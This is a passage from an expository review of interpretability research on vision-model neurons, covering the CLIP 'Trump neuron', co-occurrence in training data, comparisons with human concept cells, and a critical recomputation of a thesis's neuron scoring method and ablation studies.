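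Matched controls have a different weakness, because researchers can match only the features they think of. If many sailboat photographs came from one agency and carried its watermark, controls matched on water, sky and colour could still lack the watermark. If researchers edited out the boat instead, a neuron that responds to the watermark would keep responding, which would expose the problem even if nobody had suspected it. But removing the boat also removes the white triangle of its sail, its mast and its reflection, and researchers would have to think of further edits to separate those from the boat. Golbari and colleagues accept that their regions may be specific only relative to the alternatives they tested.

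Edits to sailboat pictures also can't reveal an unrelated second preference, such as the invented neuron's response to striped awnings.

Even a perfect image editor couldn't remove some concepts without changing something else in the picture. BrainTRACE's remaining false positives often involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and lighting contrast, and many of the pictures meant to exclude these still contained them. An outdoor scene is hard to draw without sky, and replacing the sky with a ceiling also changes the light and the setting. Testing Bocini's raised-hand neuron is similarly difficult because lowering the hand also moves the arm, so the test can't separate a response to the gesture from a response to an upright arm. Pictures of people reaching for a high shelf would be a better control, as long as the researcher doesn't count those as raised hands.

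## Has the neuron learned the concept or what accompanied it in the training data?

A supposed Donald Trump neuron might still respond to a photograph of Mike Pence, Trump's first-term vice president, after a researcher removes every trace of Trump from it. Researchers can't use matched controls or counterfactual images to attribute this response to traces of Trump in the picture, because none remain. The neuron may have learned to respond to both men because they often appeared together in the training data.

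CLIP's training could easily have this effect, because the caption of a photograph of Pence may well mention Trump. A neuron that responds to both men would help CLIP match that photograph to its caption, even if the two men never appeared in a picture together. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind OpenAI's article, describes a CLIP neuron that responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Spiders and Spider-Man probably appear together in few photographs, but both names contain that word.

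### The Trump neuron

For each neuron in CLIP's last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues looked at synthetic images optimised to activate it, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 38 interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things that were each interpretable, and they could not interpret the remaining three.

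Donald Trump was the only person for whom "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found a neuron in every CLIP model it studied. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to Mike Pence, his former vice president, and to Steve Bannon, a former adviser.

To see what the neuron does between its strongest and weakest responses, the researchers used images from the same source as CLIP's training data:

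1. They divided the range from the lowest activation to the highest into equal intervals.
2. They sampled a fixed number of images from each interval, which meant checking millions of images to fill the most extreme ones.
3. A person chose categories and sorted the images into them without seeing the activations.
4. They calculated the share of each category at each level of activation.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports labels for about 650 images for the Trump neuron and more than 1,500 in total, including those for a region neuron and a "mental illness" neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated the Trump neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These are standard deviations of the neuron's activation across the dataset, measured from zero, so they aren't comparable with Bocini's effect sizes. A campaign hat could count as related to Trump,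 so the neuron could meet this standard without being specific to Trump himself.

A second experiment selected images by person instead of by activation. The researchers searched Google Images for eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed pictures that didn't clearly show the person's face, and recorded the neuron's median activation for each person. The medians followed the researchers' informal sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump.

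Using the same search phrase for everyone helps rule out microphones and lecterns as the explanation. But a clear photograph of Pence's face could still include a campaign sign with Trump's name on it, and this neuron responds to text. Cropping the pictures to the face would have made the result more convincing.

### Why the top images aren't enough

Strong activations are much rarer than weak ones, so the most activating images may be unlike most of the images that activate a neuron. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher runs a million images through a Trump neuron and gets these results:

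| Activation, in standard deviations | Images | Share related to Trump | Images related to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |
| 5 to 10 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| 10 to 20 | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 20 to 30 | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Above 30 | 20 | 95% | 19 |

Only 2.4% of all the images that activate the neuron above 2 standard deviations are related to Trump, and the top interval contains fewer than 2% of those. A researcher who looked only at the top 20 images would see an almost perfect Trump detector. Pooling an equal number of images from each interval would also be misleading, giving a concept share of 47%, unless the researcher weighted each interval by how many images fall in it.

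Labelling by activation level therefore shows what an activation of a given strength probably means, but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses. Goh and colleagues note that their graphs show precision but not recall. Most missed pictures would be among the many images with activations near zero, and a small sample of those images is unlikely to include them. The experiment with eleven people partly addresses this problem because it starts from pictures of a known person.

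The researchers call the region neuron an East Africa neuron, although the word it responds to most strongly is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who saw only the images that activated it most strongly could mistake it for a neuron that responds to national symbols.

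Before the ReLU step replaces negative values with zero, photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags push the Trump neuron well below zero. The labelled sample contained only four such images, so the researchers collected the top ten Google results for "black rights" and for "gay rights". These gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. The next layer never receives these negative values, but they show what counts as evidence against the neuron firing.

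### Other neurons with associations

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons they studied into 16 families: regions, people, emotions, religions, personal traits, art styles, image features, holidays, fictional universes, brands, typography, abstract concepts, counting, times, colours and a group of polysemantic neurons. Many of these neurons respond to something associated with their main concept:

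| Neuron | Also responds to |
|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Michelle Obama |
| Morning | Breakfast |
| Hitler | German food |
| Mental illness | Drugs |
| Entrepreneurship | California on a map |
| Cold | The Arctic on a map |

Some associations could do harm. OpenAI reports a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism and an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America. If a researcher tested the second neuron only against images of kitchens and dogs, the label "immigration" would look accurate, and the researcher would miss the link with Latin America.

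Later models have similar units. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a "British" feature that responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, and to words, mostly city names. These things have little in common visually, so the feature must depend on some learned association.

A neuron can also respond to things that don't usually appear together. One of the polysemantic neurons that Goh and colleagues found responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Their shared first letters probably explain this better than frequent appearances together do. Goh and colleagues also mention that such combinations may be coincidences. So a neuron's response to two things isn't enough to show that their co-occurrence in the training data caused it.

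### One person or a topic?

The neuron may be specific to Trump and respond weakly to his associates because they share some of the features it uses. Pence is an older white man with pale hair who often wears a suit and stands in front of flags. A neuron that adds up visual evidence for Trump would respond somewhat to a picture of Pence, just as a good mushroom detector might respond somewhat to an umbrella. If very strong activations nearly always indicate Trump, it seems reasonable to call it a Trump neuron.

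Alternatively, the neuron may encode a topic, such as Trump's politics, for which Trump is the strongest evidence. Goh and colleagues favour this view. They compare such neurons to the topics that language models learn from words used in similar contexts, and describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "the tallest peak".

The two readings make different predictions about pictures that separate appearance from association:

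| Picture | If the neuron is specific to Trump | If it encodes a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pence alone, with no text or political symbols | No more activation than for a similar-looking politician with no link to Trump | More activation than for that politician |
| An unknown man who looks like Trump, in an ordinary setting | More activation than for Pence | Possibly less than for Pence |
| The written name "Trump" | Strong activation, if the neuron represents the person and not only the face | Strong activation |
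| The written name "Pence" | About the same as for other surnames | More than for other surnames |

The lookalike has to be unknown because pictures of a famous impersonator would probably have captions that mention Trump. Even then, a strong response would fit both readings, because a face that closely resembles Trump's is evidence for the topic as well as the person. A weak response to a close lookalike and a stronger one to Pence would be hard to explain if the neuron had learned the person. Goh and colleagues report no lookalike test.

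Testing the neuron on Trump's written name can rule out that it detects only his face, but can't show which reading is correct either. Chen reports in *AI scientists found models are independently developing 'Trump neurons'* that Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, has said the neuron responds to the word "Trump". Pence's written name would be more informative because it doesn't look like Trump's face.

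The existing evidence favours the topic reading, although not conclusively. A response to faces like Trump's would not obviously explain why the neuron gives lower values for a rainbow flag than for other pictures without him, but a response to a political topic might. Goh and colleagues also found that most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and that the Trump neuron contributes to the model's representation of Pence, so the network seems to use the neuron's weaker responses too. If so, treating its response to Pence as an error would miss part of what it does.

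Above a high activation threshold, "Trump" may predict the neuron's responses almost as well as "Trump's politics" does. The labels differ at lower activations, which are far more common. A researcher who labels the neuron "Trump" should therefore say at what level of activation the label applies.

### Associations in human neurons

Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's person neurons to the human neurons that Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, which many researchers call concept cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that these cells respond to a person's written and spoken name as well as to photographs. A cell sometimes responds to more than one person. One responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, and another to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when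 they were constantly in the news together.

Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each cell helps represent between 50 and 150 people or objects. They consider this an upper limit, partly because researchers choose pictures that are important to the patient and so more likely to produce a response.

The cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, another actress in *Friends*, is less convincing evidence of association because the two women look alike. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested for association systematically with recordings from 49 patients. In some sessions, patients rated how closely 10 to 15 of the people and places they had seen were related. For all 99 sessions, the researchers also compared the number of web pages that mentioned two names together with the number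 that mentioned each name.

Of 550 units that responded to at least one picture, 261 responded to more than one. Pairs of pictures that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs. One cell responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient considered related to one of them.

De Falco and colleagues also tested several other explanations. Three measures of visual similarity explained the results less well than association did, at least for units that were clearly single neurons, but these measures compared pixels and could miss a resemblance between two faces. Better evidence against visual similarity comes from pairs such as an actor and a place, which were also more closely associated than usual when they activated the same single neuron. The neurons probably didn't respond just because one picture reminded the patient of another,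 since the responses began after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 in an earlier study of recall.

Most associated pictures still don't activate a given cell. A cell that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of also responding to a strongly associated one, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one. A small test would usually miss the few that do activate it. If responses to different pictures are independent, a researcher who tries five strongly associated ones has only an 18% chance of finding one that activates the cell, and would need to try about 17 for an even chance.

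The Trump neuron seems different from the neurons in the human studies, because its responses weaken gradually as the association weakens. Part of the difference may come from the method. The human studies counted only responses that passed a strict threshold, so they may have excluded weak responses to associated people or things.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives another reason for caution about the comparison. CLIP's training requires it to connect pictures with the meaning of captions, so abstract features are less surprising in CLIP than in a network trained only on images. Feucht and Bau also note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since come to doubt that line of work.

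### Counting what appeared together

A more direct test is to count how often people or objects appear together in the training data, then check whether the counts predict a neuron's responses to each one alone. Raw counts would favour famous people, who appear in many captions with everyone. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed number of joint appearances with the number expected by chance:

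PMI = log(observed joint appearances / expected joint appearances)

Suppose 400,000 captions in a collection of 400 million mention Trump. With invented counts for three other people and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

| Person | Captions with the name | Captions that also mention Trump | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Pence | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20 | 6.0 |
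| Barack Obama | 200,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 3.9 |
| Jeff Bezos | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.3 |

Obama appears with Trump more often than Pence does, but Pence has the higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) with Trump because a much larger share of Pence's captions mention him. If co-occurrence shaped the neuron, people with a higher PMI should activate it more, even after controlling for age, clothing and facial resemblance. Testing this requires a larger sample than the one in the 2021 study, which has only ten people once Trump is excluded. With ten people, a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.28 for 50 people.

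Outsiders can't make these counts for the original CLIP because OpenAI hasn't released its training data. They can make them in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image–caption pairs built to resemble OpenAI's data, and study CLIP models trained on it. The results would apply to any Trump neurons in those models, but not necessarily to the one Goh and colleagues studied.

Two studies have used this collection to predict the behaviour of whole models. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy at identifying the object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation that high must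 be based on averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP's answer to a single picture is either right or wrong.

The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs less well, but Qu and Xie also found a gap of 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other things into real photographs. How well CLIP recognises an object therefore seems to depend partly on what accompanies it in the training data.

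In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a program to label the perceived gender of people in the LAION-400M dataset. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they measured how often captions containing the word came with pictures of women or men. These counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly CLIP associated each word with women or men, depending on the test pictures. Some of the rest may come from indirect links, where two things rarely appear together but often appear with the same third thing.

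These studies make it plausible that co-occurrence also shapes single neurons, but neither measured one. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that links co-occurrence counts to individual units in a CLIP-like model. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close, with a correlation of 0.965 between the hues that CLIP's colour neurons prefer and the hues in ImageNet. However, this correlation concerns how common each hue is, not what appears with it, and CLIP learned from a different collection of images, taken from the web.

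A concept's frequency in the training data probably can't predict on its own whether a neuron will form for it. Goh and colleagues found an Australia neuron in every CLIP model they examined, but a United Kingdom neuron in only some. They suggest that a Europe neuron can cover the United Kingdom, whereas Australia has no obvious larger group.

### Planting an association

A strong correlation between a neuron's response and co-occurrence counts in the training data wouldn't prove that co-occurrence caused the response. People who appear together also often have similar jobs, clothes and surroundings, which could also explain the response. A researcher can avoid this problem by adding an artificial association to the training data and retraining the network.

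In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) placed a pink square, 20 pixels on each side, at random positions in photographs of birds. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. In the second's, it appeared on 50% of the pictures, regardless of species. The square therefore helped to identify eiders only in the first network's training. Because both training sets contained the square, a difference in the networks' responses couldn't be due to the square being new to one of them.

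The test pictures of eiders all had a square, but the researchers cut the pictures into patches, and only some patches contained the square. They then extracted "concepts" from each network, which are patterns of activity across many neurons rather than single neurons. To compare the networks, they used the second network's activations to predict how strongly each patch would activate a concept in the first, and correlated the predictions with the actual values.

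One concept in the first network responded mainly to the pink square. Its similarity score was close to zero, so the second network's activations could not predict it. Two other concepts had high scores, so the networks still had some concepts in common. Both networks classified about 34% of the test pictures correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that a planted association can change what a network represents. The concept responded to the square itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a neuron for eiders merged with one for pink squares. The first network could have had separate neurons for the bird and the square and combined them only when classifying the species.

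To test for merging, a researcher could select eider neurons in both networks using pictures without squares, then show both networks a square on an empty background. If the square activated eider neurons only in networks that had learned to associate it with eiders, the association would be the likely cause. The test would require several networks of each kind, because different training runs can produce different neurons.

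A similar experiment with a CLIP-like model could separate the effect of appearing in the same picture from that of being mentioned in the same caption. The researcher could invent two people and train one model on pictures that show them together, and another on separate pictures whose captions mention both. If one person's neuron responded to the other only in the first model, appearing in the same picture would matter more. If it responded to the other person in the second model, a shared caption would be enough, as it may have been for Trump and Pence.

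## Do selective neurons affect the model, and do people recognise what they respond to?

Bocini gave each of the ten CLIP neurons three scores in addition to selectivity, for causal impact, robustness and human consistency. A selectivity score only compares activations on two sets of ordinary images, so it can't show whether a neuron has these other properties. A neuron could respond only to sailboats and still have no effect on CLIP's output, because the next layer might not use its activation. It might also stop responding after someone adds a little noise to the photographs, or respond most strongly to images in which nobody sees a boat.

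### Causal impact

CLIP turns each image into a list of 640 numbers, called an embedding. Bocini multiplied a neuron's whole activation map by a factor λ, left the other neurons alone, and ran the rest of the network. A factor of 0 removes the neuron's response (researchers call this ablation) and a factor of 2 doubles it. If E is the original embedding and E_λ the altered one, the relative change is:

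Δ_λ = length of (E_λ − E) / length of E

The causal score averages these changes over 30 concept images by default and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

C = 1 − exp(−(mean Δ₀ + mean Δ₂)/2)

The sailboat neuron has a C of 0.136, which corresponds to an average change of 0.146, or about 15% of the embedding's length. The thesis doesn't report the same measurement for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to judge whether this change is large.

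The score C also counts changes that can't affect how CLIP matches images to captions. CLIP matches them by the angle between their embeddings, so making the image embedding 15% longer without turning it would raise C but leave every match the same. A change of this size can turn the embedding by at most 8.4 degrees, so its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.989. That turn could still change which of two captions CLIP ranks higher if they fit almost equally well.

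A more direct test would measure how well sailboat photographs match the word "sailboat" before and after ablating the neuron. If the neuron matters for sailboats in particular, this match should fall more than the match with "motorboat", and more than it does after ablating an equally active random neuron.

### Robustness

For the second score, Bocini altered the concept images with random noise, with mosaics that shuffle parts of the picture, and with adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to disrupt a model. Only altered images in which people still recognised the concept counted. The average activation on altered images, divided by the average on clean ones, gives a ratio r. One ratio covers noise and mosaics together, and another covers the attacks:

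R = (s(r₁) + s(r₂))/2, where s(r) is the smaller of r and 1/r

A neuron whose average activation stays the same scores 1, and one whose average halves or doubles scores 0.5. In the thesis's worked example, altering three sailboat photographs lowered the neuron's activations from 2.8, 2.0 and 3.5 to 1.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The neuron's overall R is 0.161.

A neuron with a low R may still distinguish sailboats from other things. Suppose noise lowers the activation from 3.0 to 0.5 on every sailboat image and from 0.2 to 0.03 on every control. R is 0.17, but the AUC is still 1. A high R can also be misleading, because noise that doubles the activation on half of the images and eliminates it on the rest leaves the average unchanged. Comparing altered concept images with controls altered in the same way would avoid both problems.

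Some of the alterations are also large. The mosaics shuffle 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture, and a neuron that detects a boat's outline should respond less when that outline is broken up.

### Human consistency

The third score comes from 110 online participants, with 20 to 30 people seeing each image. For each neuron, Bocini selected the concept images, clean or altered, that activated it above the 95th percentile of the clean controls. The selection also included DeepDream images, which a program creates by repeatedly adjusting pixels to increase the neuron's activation. The score is:

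H = selected images in which people recognised the concept / all selected images

This selection includes only photographs that show the concept. It would exclude a photograph of an empty sea that strongly activated the sailboat neuron, so H can't show that the neuron responds to water. For photographs, H mainly measures how easily people can name a sailboat in a damaged picture. Only the DeepDream images test whether people see the concept in something the neuron has shaped.

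In tests of the Trump neuron, people recognised Trump in 64% to 66% of images with noise, mosaics or attacks. They recognised him in none of the DeepDream images, which look like abstract patterns but activated the neuron most. This is evidence that the neuron can activate very strongly without a recognisable image of Trump, although the DeepDream images are unlike anything CLIP normally receives.

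H also depends on the mix of photographs and DeepDream images. Suppose people recognise a concept in 90% of photographs and in no DeepDream images. If 120 photographs and 30 DeepDream images are above the threshold, H is 0.72. If alteration weakens the neuron so that only 30 photographs are above the threshold, along with the 30 DeepDream images, H falls to 0.45, although people recognise the concept just as well.

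The thesis gives two versions of the question put to participants. A diagram of the method shows "What is the main object, person, or text in this image?", with space for two nouns. The appendix gives "Does this image contain [CONCEPT]?", followed by two text boxes. The second version would tell people the answer and could greatly inflate H. Participants more likely saw the first, because a yes-or-no question doesn't need two text boxes, and the answers for the sailboat neuron included "yacht", "sunset" and "abstract patterns".

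The marking was lenient. It accepted synonyms, partial matches and words with a spelling similarity above 0.7, so "tire" would count as "fire" (similarity 0.75).

### Ten neurons with four scores

Bocini averages the three new scores with selectivity, S, to get a single number called InterpScore:

InterpScore = (S + C + R + H)/4

| Neuron | S | C | R | H | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
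| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 | 0.563 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Droplets | 1.000 | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 | 0.526 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Australia | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
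| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

The sailboat and Trump neurons have the same average score, 0.533, but the Trump neuron's causal score is about twice as high, while people recognised sailboats much more often. The average does not show the difference in causal scores, which would matter to anyone who wants to change CLIP's output.

The puppy neuron ranks last because it has the lowest robustness and human consistency (H), though its causal score is slightly above average. Its H of 0.204 is probably low mostly because of altered and DeepDream images, since people correctly named the subject of clean images about 95% of the time across all concepts. The neuron's low robustness may also have kept many altered photographs below the threshold, which would give the DeepDream images more weight.

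The Arabic neuron has the highest robustness of the ten and the second-lowest human consistency. It may be robust because it responds to individual letters or strokes, which stay intact in a shuffled picture even when the words don't. Human consistency may be low because people answered "writing" or "text", which are reasonable descriptions but not the label. If so, the low H reflects the choice of label more than a fault in the neuron.

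The caption to the thesis's table describes this neuron as having "zero causality", but the neuron's C in the table is 0.207, the fourth highest. The caption also calls the raised-hand neuron's selectivity moderate, although its S is 0.999. The table's numbers are consistent with one another, since every InterpScore is the average of the four scores.

### Checking the correlations

To support the claim that a combined score predicts what people recognise better than selectivity does, Bocini compares H with the average of S, C and R alone, which avoids counting the human score on both sides. Several of the reported results don't match the table:

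| Comparison | Reported in the thesis | Recomputed from its table |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between (S + C + R)/3 and H | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Linear correlation between (S + C + R)/3 and H | Not reported | −0.07 |
| Gain in explained variance over S alone | 0.20 | At most 0.004 |
| Rank correlation between C and R | −0.76 | 0.02 |

The third row follows from the second. A linear correlation of −0.07 explains about 0.4% of the variation in H, and selectivity can't explain a negative share of it, so the gain can't be larger than 0.004.

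The last row matters because the thesis presents the correlation of −0.76 as a trade-off between causal impact and robustness. However, its appendix gives a linear correlation of −0.13 between them, which agrees with the table. The published table shows no trade-off, though the main text may have used other data or an earlier version of the scores.

Even the reported correlation of 0.33 would be weak evidence, since its p-value is 0.35. With ten neurons, the 95% confidence interval for the recomputed linear correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.59. Removing a single neuron can change the sign of the recomputed correlation, which is 0.31 without the Arabic neuron and −0.39 without the puppy neuron. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33 would require about 70 neurons.

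Equal weights don't give the four scores equal influence on the ranking either, because S is almost constant and H varies far more than C. In this table, H accounts for about 77% of the variation in InterpScore, R for 23% and C for less than 1%. A score calculated without C has a correlation of 0.97 with the full score. The ranking of these neurons therefore depends mostly on H, which measures how often people named the concept.

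The ten neurons show that units with nearly identical selectivity can differ widely in other ways. For example, the gap in human consistency between the neurons for fire and puppies is many times its standard error. But ten neurons are too few to show how the scores relate to one another.

### Training networks to be less selective

An older line of research asked whether networks need selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained image classifiers while directly rewarding or penalising selectivity. They measured selectivity with the class-conditional mean index, taking the class with the highest average activation for each neuron, and trained each network to minimise:

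classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α pushes the neurons towards responding equally to all classes, and a positive α pushes them towards responding to one.

A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy was still about 51.6% when selectivity was reduced to 0.12. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% with α at 5.

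The penalty might have only shifted the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by looking for the most selective linear combinations, and found that these had become less selective too.

This is good evidence that a classifier can work well with much less selectivity than it normally learns. But the penalty produces a different network, one that has learned to work without relying on selective neurons, so we can't conclude from this that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. The results are also averages over whole networks trained to sort images into fixed classes, and CLIP wasn't trained that way.

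In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of selective neurons on the model depends on the layer and the stage of training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply at the start and then fell back in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the beginning impaired learning, but penalising it from the fifth pass through the training images made little difference.

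They also ablated neurons in trained networks. Removing the most class-selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. Bocini's ten neurons are in the last block of CLIP's convolutional layers, where selective neurons seem most likely to matter, although a result from a classifier may not apply to CLIP.

### Removing one neuron or many

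Ablating a single neuron can understate its importance when other neurons do the same job. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studied this in a vision-transformer version of CLIP, where many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can partly compensate for an ablated one.

Researchers removed the influence of a whole layer of neurons in CLIP in two ways. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the later layers adjust, CLIP classified 52.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed only what the neurons contributed to the output through later attention heads, without letting the rest of the network adjust, accuracy was 29.6%. The first test therefore understated how much the neurons normally contribute.

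Measured the second way, each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. But a single neuron's effects often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, so a neuron can affect few images without being specific to one concept.

Later layers are less likely to compensate for the removal of one of Bocini's neurons, because only a pooling layer and a final projection come after it. But if ten neurons all move the embedding towards "sailboat", removing one will still have only a modest effect.

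More recent studies avoid the problem by removing whole groups of selective units. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained an image, sound and text model so that units with similar responses are close together on a two-dimensional sheet. When they suppressed the 10% of image-processing units most selective for faces, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. Suppressing units selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

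Individually, these units can be much less selective than Bocini's. The model's face region had a selectivity of d′ = 0.36, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60 under the usual normal assumptions. Many weakly selective units can evidently have a large combined effect on the model.

Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with written words in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*. They showed a large vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, pictures of words and control images of scrambled words, faces and objects. They ranked units by how much more strongly each responded to words than to the controls, then set more and more of the top units to zero until the model did badly on a reading test. They had to set 6.89% of the units in the layers they studied to zero to reach that point.

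| Units set to zero | Telling real words from invented ones | Visual puzzles | Matching sentences to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-selective | −32% | No significant change | +10% |
| Random, from the same layers | −21% | −21% | −13% |

The researchers kept removing units until reading got worse, so the drop was partly guaranteed, although they confirmed it on new words. Removing random units also harmed reading. The stronger evidence is that removing word-selective units spared the other abilities, while removing the same number of random units didn't.

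That evidence is also limited, because Honarmand and colleagues tested the model on only twelve visual puzzles and chose the type of layer after trying several. The units they chose are in the part of the model that produces language. Ablating word-selective units in the part that processes images impaired the model's performance on the puzzles more than its reading.

They also tried multiplying the units' activations by other factors. Positive factors had little effect, and negative ones made the answers incoherent. Setting the activations to zero was the only change that reliably impaired reading and nothing else. A score that averages the effects of removal and doubling, as Bocini's does, could therefore hide the difference between them.

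Several other studies found that a neuron's activation is a poor predictor of its importance to the model. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) ranked neurons in two vision-language models by different measures and masked the top 1%. Masking the neurons with the largest causal effect on the output lowered performance by an average of 18% in one model and 22% in the other. With a ranking based on the entropy of activations, masking the top neurons improved performance on two of the four tasks.

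A unit that is active for a class can even make the model less likely to choose that class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), researchers identified groups of units in a vision transformer that were active for particular classes. In the deeper half of the network, ablating these groups harmed other classes more than the class they were active for. Choosing units by their contribution to the output worked better. Similarly, a neuron that responds to sailboats could help CLIP reject "sailboat" as a caption. C would be just as high as if the neuron helped CLIP choose that caption, because C ignores the direction of the change.

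Ablating larger sets of connected neurons can have much clearer effects. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced such sets for individual concepts in a version of CLIP. Ablating them lowered classification accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Asking people what they see

Human consistency tests whether people can name a concept that the researcher has already chosen. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead showed people what activates a unit and asked them to work out what it responds to. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants across six vision transformers.

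They didn't test single neurons, because these often respond to several unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of the active regions, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then did one of two tasks:

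- In the localizability task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.
- In the semanticity task, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the active parts of the nine images, and another model to measure how far different people's descriptions agreed.

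| Model | Training | Localizability | Match with images | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

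People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four similarly sized models trained without class labels. The differences in how well descriptions matched the images are larger than they look, because chance on that scale is about 0.19 and the highest scores were only about 0.35.

Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement. A researcher who feels sure of a neuron's concept after looking at its top images could make the same mistake.

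Colin and colleagues conclude that how well people understand a model's features is unrelated to how well the model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which isn't significant in a sample this small but would be substantial if real.

As a control, Colin and colleagues repeated a task from an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people chose which of two images would activate a unit more. They tested two of the same models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit prefers. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out one answer. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, 83%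 against 80%, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its control baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.
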